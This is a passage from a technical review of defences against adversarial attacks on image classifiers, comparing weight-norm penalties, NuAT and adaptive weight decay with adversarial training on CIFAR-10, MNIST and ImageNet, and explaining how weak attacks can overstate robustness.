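where f(X) is a matrix with one row of class scores per image. With 128 images and ten classes, the matrix is 128 × 10 and m²n is only 12,800, so the decomposition costs next to nothing. To create X̃, NuAT adds random noise and takes one gradient step of size ε. In alternate batches, that step also tries to increase the nuclear norm, which spreads the attacks over more of the wrong classes.

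The table shows results for WideResNet-34-10, a wide 34-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255. The number of passes is (attack steps + 1) × epochs, a rough measure that leaves out extra forward passes. TRADES penalises changes in the predictions caused by an attack, and AWP perturbs the weights as well as the images. NuAT2-WA is a two-step version of NuAT that averages the weights over training.

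| Method | Attack steps | Epochs | Passes over the data | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, random start | 1 | 30 | 60 | 43.1% |
| NuAT | 1 | 55 | 110 | 50.8% |
| NuAT2-WA | 2 | 80 | 240 | 54.8% |
| TRADES | 10 | 110 | 1,210 | 53.8% |
| PGD | 10 | 200 | 2,200 | 52.2% |
| AWP | 11 | 200 | 2,400 | 56.2% |

NuAT comes within 1.4 points of ten-step PGD with a twentieth of the passes, and NuAT2-WA does better than PGD with about a ninth. Sriramanan and colleagues report that AWP took eight times as much computation as NuAT2-WA, close to the ratio of ten in the table. Part of the saving comes from shorter training rather than fewer attack steps. NuAT becomes less stable in large networks and long runs. A hybrid version switches to two attack steps when the training loss on clean images drops suddenly, a sign that the one-step attack has stopped working.

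An ordinary run of 55 epochs takes 55 passes, so NuAT uses about twice as much compute as training with an l1 penalty. A weight penalty on this network could save at most about half of the compute NuAT uses.

### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim remove the attack. Their scheme uses the fact that a vector z has the same length as |z|, its entrywise absolute value. This means some Householder reflection I − 2vvᵀ, where v has length 1, turns z into |z|. Since ReLU(z) is the average of z and |z|, a ReLU layer acts on its current input as I − vvᵀ. For example, if z = (3, −4), then v = (0, 1) and ReLU(z) = (3, 0).

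Expanding the network in this way, and leaving out biases, gives

f(x) = Wₘ⋯W₁x + φ₁ + … + φₘ₋₁

The first term uses the same product of weights as the joint penalty. To compute φᵢ, the scheme subtracts the input of the i-th ReLU layer from its output and passes the difference through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. It then adds a random multiple of each φᵢ to the class scores and penalises the resulting change in the prediction. This acts on the part of the network that the joint penalty leaves out, without differentiating with respect to the image.

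On MNIST, an epoch with the penalties took 12.7 seconds, 2.4 times as long as an ordinary epoch and the same as an epoch of PGD training with about 2.8 steps. An epoch of 40-step PGD took 8.7 times as long as one with the penalties. However, Johnson and Rim selected their final network from 25 random initialisations by validation accuracy. If the method needs that selection, the 25 runs together take 318 seconds per epoch, almost three times as long as one run of 40-step PGD. Johnson and Rim also note that single-step methods still take less compute.

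Each budget limits the l2 length of the perturbation to a fraction of the image's length. All the defended networks trained with a fraction of 0.075, and the attack was AutoAttack.

| Relative l2 budget | No defence | Householder scheme | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.075 | 88.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 0.15 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

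At a budget of 0.075, the scheme achieves about four fifths of the gain from 40-step PGD. This result is more informative than the one Johnson and Rim emphasise, which is that the scheme matches 3-step PGD up to a budget of 0.02. That match means little because the undefended network also loses less than one point at 0.02. The experiments cover only MNIST.

### The cost of choosing λ

Adversarial training takes its main setting, ε, from the attack it is meant to resist, but a penalty's strength, λ, has to be found by search, with a full training run for each candidate. Langenberg and colleagues allow each layer its own λ for the l1 penalty and another for the nuclear norm. Even with only one of these penalties, trying every combination of five values across the six layers of their MNIST network would take 5⁶ = 15,625 runs. They kept the search small by applying these two penalties to only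 the first one or two layers, and published clean accuracies for four combinations on each network.

By Johnson and Rim's timings, one run of seven-step PGD training takes as long as 4.4 ordinary runs, so trying even five values of λ takes longer. Trying about 20 values takes as long as one run of 40-step PGD training. The trainer also has to attack each candidate network, because clean accuracy is a poor guide to the best λ. A 20-step PGD attack on 10,000 images takes 200,000 forward and backward passes on single images, about as many as three training epochs on MNIST.

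Setting λ automatically could shorten the search. The Householder scheme rescales λ at every step to keep the penalty at 1% of the ordinary loss, and a weight penalty could use the same rule. That would replace one λ per layer with a single percentage, but the trainer would still have to find a percentage that works.

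## Robustness compared with adversarial training under strong attacks

Anyone who chooses λ by attacking candidate networks will choose badly if the attack is weak. An attack finds only real adversarial examples but may miss some, so measured robust accuracy is never below the true figure and can be far above it. Under the strongest standard attacks, the best adversarially trained networks now classify about three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at an l∞ budget of 8/255. The norm-penalised CIFAR-10 networks that Liang and Huang tested with AutoAttack at that budget scored close to zero. The strongest published evidence for weight decay on CIFAR-10 comes from a network that was also adversarially trained.

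### How an attack can miss

FGSM takes a single step, so it fails if the loss bends a short distance from the image. Training can produce such a bend without moving the decision boundary farther from the image. Galloway and colleagues raise this objection to the early results for Parseval networks, which came from single-step attacks.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a WRN-28-10 trained on FGSM examples at 12/255 classified 80.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but 0.00% under AutoAttack. Even PGD with many steps can overstate a network's robustness. The paper's own single-step training method gave 51.3% accuracy at 8/255 under 50-step PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

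An attack also needs a usable gradient. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds the second-highest score by m, and the other classes are negligible. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then the gradient of m multiplied by −1/(1 + eᵐ), which is tiny when m is large. PGD under an l∞ budget uses only the gradient's sign, so in exact arithmetic its size would not matter. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 17, which removes that class's score from the gradient. Once m exceeds about 104, the second class's term also rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to use. Multiplying all the scores by 100 raises m from 2 to 200 without changing any labels, so a fragile network can look perfectly robust.

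Saturated hidden units have a similar effect. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², which rounds to zero once a unit's input exceeds about 9, and then no gradient passes back through that unit. Weight penalties usually reduce both problems by shrinking the scores and the inputs to hidden units. But a penalty on the first layer alone doesn't stop the weights in later layers from growing. Langenberg and colleagues used such penalties on a tanh network, so it would be worth checking that network for saturation.

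The Carlini–Wagner attack can overestimate robustness when a model's scores are very small. It minimises the length of the perturbation plus a constant c times a term that depends on the correct class's lead over the other classes. If a penalty divides every score by 1,000, c must be 1,000 times larger to give the same result. If the attack caps c too low, it will return long perturbations even though shorter ones exist.

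The budget matters too, because an undefended network can withstand a small enough attack, as Liang and Huang's VGG-11 largely did at 1/255.

Finally, the accuracy drop (clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack) has the same defect as the fooling ratio. Both can look better when a network is less accurate on clean images. *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification* (Pham, Ho and Doan, 2025) reports that adversarial training combined with weight decay reduced the drop under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 65.93% to 0.00%. By comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard loses 18 points under AutoAttack. Since the paper also says that clean accuracy was preserved, the more likely explanation for the zero drop is that the attack did not work. All four attacks in the study depend on the network's gradient.

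### Checks on a robustness claim

The easiest way to check whether an attack is strong enough is to give it more steps. With a random start, a pixel's perturbation may begin at +ε when the most damaging value is −ε, so the attack must be able to move it by 2ε. At a budget of 8/255 with steps of 2/255, that takes eight steps, and a curved loss needs more. If accuracy is still falling when the number of steps rises from 20 to 100, 20 steps were too few.

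Restarts reduce the chance that an attack fails because of an unlucky starting point. If one run succeeds on a vulnerable image with probability 0.2, ten independent runs all fail only about 11% of the time. An evaluator should therefore count an image as robust only if every run fails.

AutoAttack covers much of this automatically. One of its two PGD versions uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the correct class's lead over its best rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so confident predictions do not make the attack's gradient vanish. The full set of attacks takes a lot of computation, but a reduced version gives similar results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran both PGD versions and Square Attack on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and its accuracy figures were only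 about 0.5% above those on the leaderboard.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes perturbations on another network, such as the same architecture trained without the penalty, and applies them to the penalised one. An attacker who can inspect the penalised network should always do at least as well by attacking it directly, so if the transferred perturbations do more damage, the direct attack has failed. The same reasoning applies to attacks that use only the network's outputs. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes software for automated testing, includes this comparison in its preliminary checks and sets a threshold of 0.15 for the difference between the two kinds of attack.

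Raising ε can show that an attack is too weak without comparing it to a second attack. With an l∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, since every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle of the range. A classifier gives that grey image one label, so its true robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on ten equally common classes. If accuracy is still 30% under an attack with this budget, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. Galloway and colleagues credit Athalye and colleagues (2018) with the rule of raising ε until accuracy reaches zero. They usually follow it because they found that the range between chance and zero is informative too.

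Passing all these tests does not prove that a defence is robust, because AutoAttack is a fixed procedure and a designer can tune a defence to it, deliberately or not. The *RobustBench* leaderboard therefore invites adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. It especially asks for them where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness.

### The current level of adversarial training

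*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the clean and robust accuracy of 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. These are the leaders and averages for each dataset and budget under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Leader, clean | Leader, attacked | Average, clean | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 91.79% | 76.36% |
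| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 73.12% | 46.69% |

All four leading models on the leaderboard combine adversarial training with MeanSparse, a step applied after training that makes the network's features, rather than its weights, sparser.

The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so it may lag behind the field. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. That would be a gain of nine points over the leader if both results used the same norm and perturbation budget.

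Improving robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 now takes a lot of compute. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% and fitted curves that relate robust accuracy to network size and the amount and quality of the data. The curves level off near 90%. From a small trial with attacked images that had fooled their best network, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some perturbations change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Perfect robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 is therefore not a sensible target.

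Part of the recent gain may not carry over to new images. Many leading networks train on very large sets of synthetic images, and Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate in *Rethinking RobustBench* whether the similarity of these images to the test images inflates the scores.

For a weight penalty on an ordinary network, a fairer benchmark than 75% is ordinary adversarial training of a small network without extra data. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, trained with ten-step PGD had 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.29% at 16/255.

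Penalties also fall far short of this lower mark. Liang and Huang's networks, the clearest case of norm penalties tested under AutoAttack without adversarial training, had almost no accuracy left at 4/255, half the budget. Nobody appears to have published an AutoAttack result for a network trained with only the l1, nuclear-norm or joint penalty. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound do better against l2 attacks, but they rely on a constraint and a suitable loss instead of a penalty. One of them, CPL XL, has 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 36/255, according to *LipShiFT* (2025).

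Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, a loss that a good penalty might avoid. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust networks were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 (l∞ attacks), 17.5 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. About half the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a clean accuracy for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average gap is 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 and 14.0 for CIFAR-100.

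### The case for weight decay on CIFAR-10

To test whether their case for weight decay held beyond linear classifiers, Galloway and colleagues compared a small convolutional network with the adversarially trained WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues. The small network has four layers and about 185,000 weights, 0.4% as many as the WideResNet has. It uses ReLUs but no biases, pooling or batch normalisation.

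Without biases or batch normalisation, halving the weights of all four layers divides the class scores by 16. As in a linear classifier, this does not move the decision boundaries, but images the network already classifies correctly keep contributing to the loss.

The CIFAR-10 experiments combine adversarial training with weight decay, although the paper's title sets one against the other. Two versions of the small network, CNN and CNN-L2, trained for 50 epochs on clean images and then for 200 epochs on PGD examples with a budget of 8/255. CNN-L2 also had an l2 penalty with λ = 0.001, so comparing the two versions shows what decay adds to adversarial training. Comparing CNN-L2 with the WideResNet mixes the effect of decay with those of size, architecture and training procedure.

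Under a 20-step PGD attack, weight decay usually raised the small network's accuracy by three to six points at budgets below 16/255, and by at most 6.8 points, at 5/255. Above 16/255 the network did better without decay, but its accuracy had by then fallen to about 15%. Decay was therefore a useful but modest addition at the budgets that matter.

The WideResNet was more accurate than CNN-L2 under l∞ attacks up to a budget of about 40/255. CNN-L2's lead at larger budgets is weak evidence of greater robustness, because its accuracy was near the 10% expected from guessing and the attack had become unreliable. Twenty steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 40/255, so at larger budgets the attack could not use the whole allowed range, and the result depended increasingly on the random noise it started from.

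CNN-L2 did much better against random pixel swaps, a form of l0 perturbation. With 26% of the values swapped, it had 63.1% accuracy, while the adversarially trained WideResNet had 31.7% and an ordinarily trained WideResNet had 15.4%. It overtook the adversarially trained WideResNet once swaps affected about 11% of the values. CNN-L2 also beat CNN at every level of swapping, so decay helped within the small architecture too. But random swaps aren't chosen to cause errors, so they test resistance to noise more than to an attacker.

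CNN-L2's advantage over the WideResNet nearly disappeared against an l0 attack that searches for which values to change. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack uses the network's gradients to choose pairs of values and sets them to their maximum, repeating this until the network gives the image a chosen wrong label. Galloway and colleagues ran it on 100 images, targeting every wrong label in turn and allowing changes to at most 1% of the values. It succeeded in 26.9% of attempts on CNN-L2 and 28.4% on the WideResNet. With a 5% limit and ten images, it succeeded in 88% and 89% of attempts, respectively.

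They also tested how the networks respond to images of pure noise. A single gradient step towards a chosen class often made CNN-L2 predict that class, but never with a probability above one half at a step size of 16/255, where the attack was close to its most successful. The WideResNet was more than twice as confident at every step size. Weight decay may not explain CNN-L2's lower confidence, because the small networks also trained with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain and so discourages confident predictions. In a longer attack starting from noise, CNN-L2 was the more confident of the two small networks, at 41–81% against 32–63%.

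Galloway and colleagues acknowledge that CNN-L2 is less accurate than the WideResNet on clean images. The text of the paper does not give CNN-L2's clean accuracy, but it is presumably above the 63.1% that remained after the swaps.

The paper's own evidence for weight decay without adversarial training is the linear classifier that separates threes from sevens. It also cites an earlier CIFAR-10 study by Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, in which shallow convolutional networks with strong decay came closer to the robustness of the adversarially trained WideResNet under l∞ attacks than the other defences Athalye and colleagues had examined. Those defences are a weak comparison because, according to Galloway and colleagues, adversarial training was the only approach examined that kept a significant gain in robustness.

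In a wider version of the small network, both weight decay and PGD training set many whole filters to zero, which bears on the 2019 proposal. Decay can do this because, over two consecutive ReLU layers, it penalises the product of the norms of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Since either kind of training can produce sparse filters, finding them in an adversarially trained network is weak evidence that they made it robust.

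### Weight decay within adversarial training

The best-supported use of a weight penalty is to improve adversarial training. Long runs often lead to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, studied how the weight decay coefficient λ affects this overfitting in a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD. With a small λ, the network overfitted. A large λ prevented overfitting but kept the network from fitting the training data, and even the best fixed value, 0.00089, left some overfitting.

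Their remedy is to change λ at every step:

λₜ = c · ‖∇L‖₂ / ‖w‖₂

Here w contains all the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to them, and c is fixed. The decay part of each update, λₜw, has length c‖∇L‖₂. For CIFAR-10, c is 0.022, so the decay part is 2.2% as long as the part that reduces the loss. Unlike ordinary decay, the penalty weakens as the gradient shrinks. Calculating it adds almost no computation. To avoid sudden changes, the method averages each new λₜ with earlier ones.

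Ghiasi and colleagues tried up to twice as many values of the fixed λ as of c, so the comparison was fair to the fixed penalty. They trained every network with seven-step PGD and tested it with AutoAttack at an l∞ budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Fixed decay, clean | Fixed decay, attacked | Adaptive decay, clean | Adaptive decay, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.31% | 45.19% | 87.08% | 50.03% |
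| CIFAR-100 | 60.15% | 22.53% | 61.39% | 27.15% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.87% | 16.73% | 48.46% | 19.74% |
| SVHN | 92.04% | 44.16% | 93.04% | 47.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.96% | 78.73% | 85.42% | 79.24% |
| Flowers | 90.98% | 32.35% | 90.39% | 39.22% |

Robust accuracy rose on all six datasets, and clean accuracy rose on all but Flowers. But the fixed-decay baseline is not strong. It reached 45.19% on CIFAR-10, below the 46.95% reached by the much smaller PreActResNet-18 with ten-step PGD, so the gain over a better baseline might be less than the five points in the table.

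Better tuning accounts for some of the benefit. On CIFAR-100, Ghiasi and colleagues also used ASAM, an optimiser that favours weights whose loss stays low under small changes to the weights. With ASAM and a fixed λ of 0.0005, robust accuracy was 22.55%. Raising λ to 0.00281 gave 26.38%, and adaptive decay gave 29.54%. That is close to the 29.80% they cite as the best published result for the same architecture without extra data, from a method that also used data augmentation and weight averaging.

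The networks with adaptive decay had much smaller weights, with the norm on CIFAR-10 falling from 35.58 to 7.11. The smaller weights may not have caused the improvement, because a WideResNet uses batch normalisation, which cancels most changes in the weights' size. Halving the weights of the normalised layers doubles their gradient and so roughly quadruples λₜ, which helps explain why the norm fell so far. The penalty probably helps mainly by changing the course of training.

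Even a small change to a fixed λ can affect robustness. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) raised the weight decay in TRADES from 0.0002 to 0.0005 and obtained 53.94% accuracy under AutoAttack with a WRN-34-10, averaged over five runs. The previous best result on the AutoAttack ranking for networks trained without extra data was 53.74%, from a larger network. Comparisons between adversarial training methods can therefore be misleading when their weight decay differs.

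In all these experiments, the penalty adds at most a few points to robustness that comes from training on attacked images.

### The penalties side by side

The table below gives the best result for each penalty in a nonlinear network without adversarial training. The matching norm comes from linear models, and for the layerwise penalties it assumes a fully connected network with one output. All budgets are measured in l∞, but their sizes and the datasets differ, so the rows do not form a ranking.

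| Penalty | Matching attack norm | Best result without adversarial training | Attack used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layerwise l1 | l∞ | Lower fooling ratio on a small MNIST network, published as a curve | Gradient attacks with up to 20 steps, ε = 0.05 | Langenberg and colleagues |
| Layerwise nuclear norm | l2 | Lower fooling ratio on Fashion-MNIST when added to an l1 penalty, with clean accuracy down to 84–86% | Gradient attacks with up to 20 steps, ε = 0.05 | Langenberg and colleagues |
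| Norm of the product (joint penalty) | l∞ | Lower fooling ratio on MNIST than with first-layer penalties alone, when combined with a first-layer l1 penalty | Gradient attacks with up to 20 steps, ε = 0.05 | Langenberg and colleagues |
| Product of Frobenius norms, with a sparsity term | l2 | 16.2% on CIFAR-10 with VGG16 | 10-step PGD, ε = 0.03 | Liu and colleagues |
| Weight decay | l2 | 13.1% on CIFAR-10 with VGG16 | 10-step PGD, ε = 0.03 | Liu and colleagues |
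| Limit on each layer's spectral norm | l2 | 43.2% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, against 37.0% without it | AutoAttack, ε = 1/255 | Liang and Huang |
| 1-path-norm | l∞ | Lower error under attack than with an l1 penalty at the same clean error, published as curves | 40-step PGD, ε from 0.05 to 0.3 | Latorre and colleagues |
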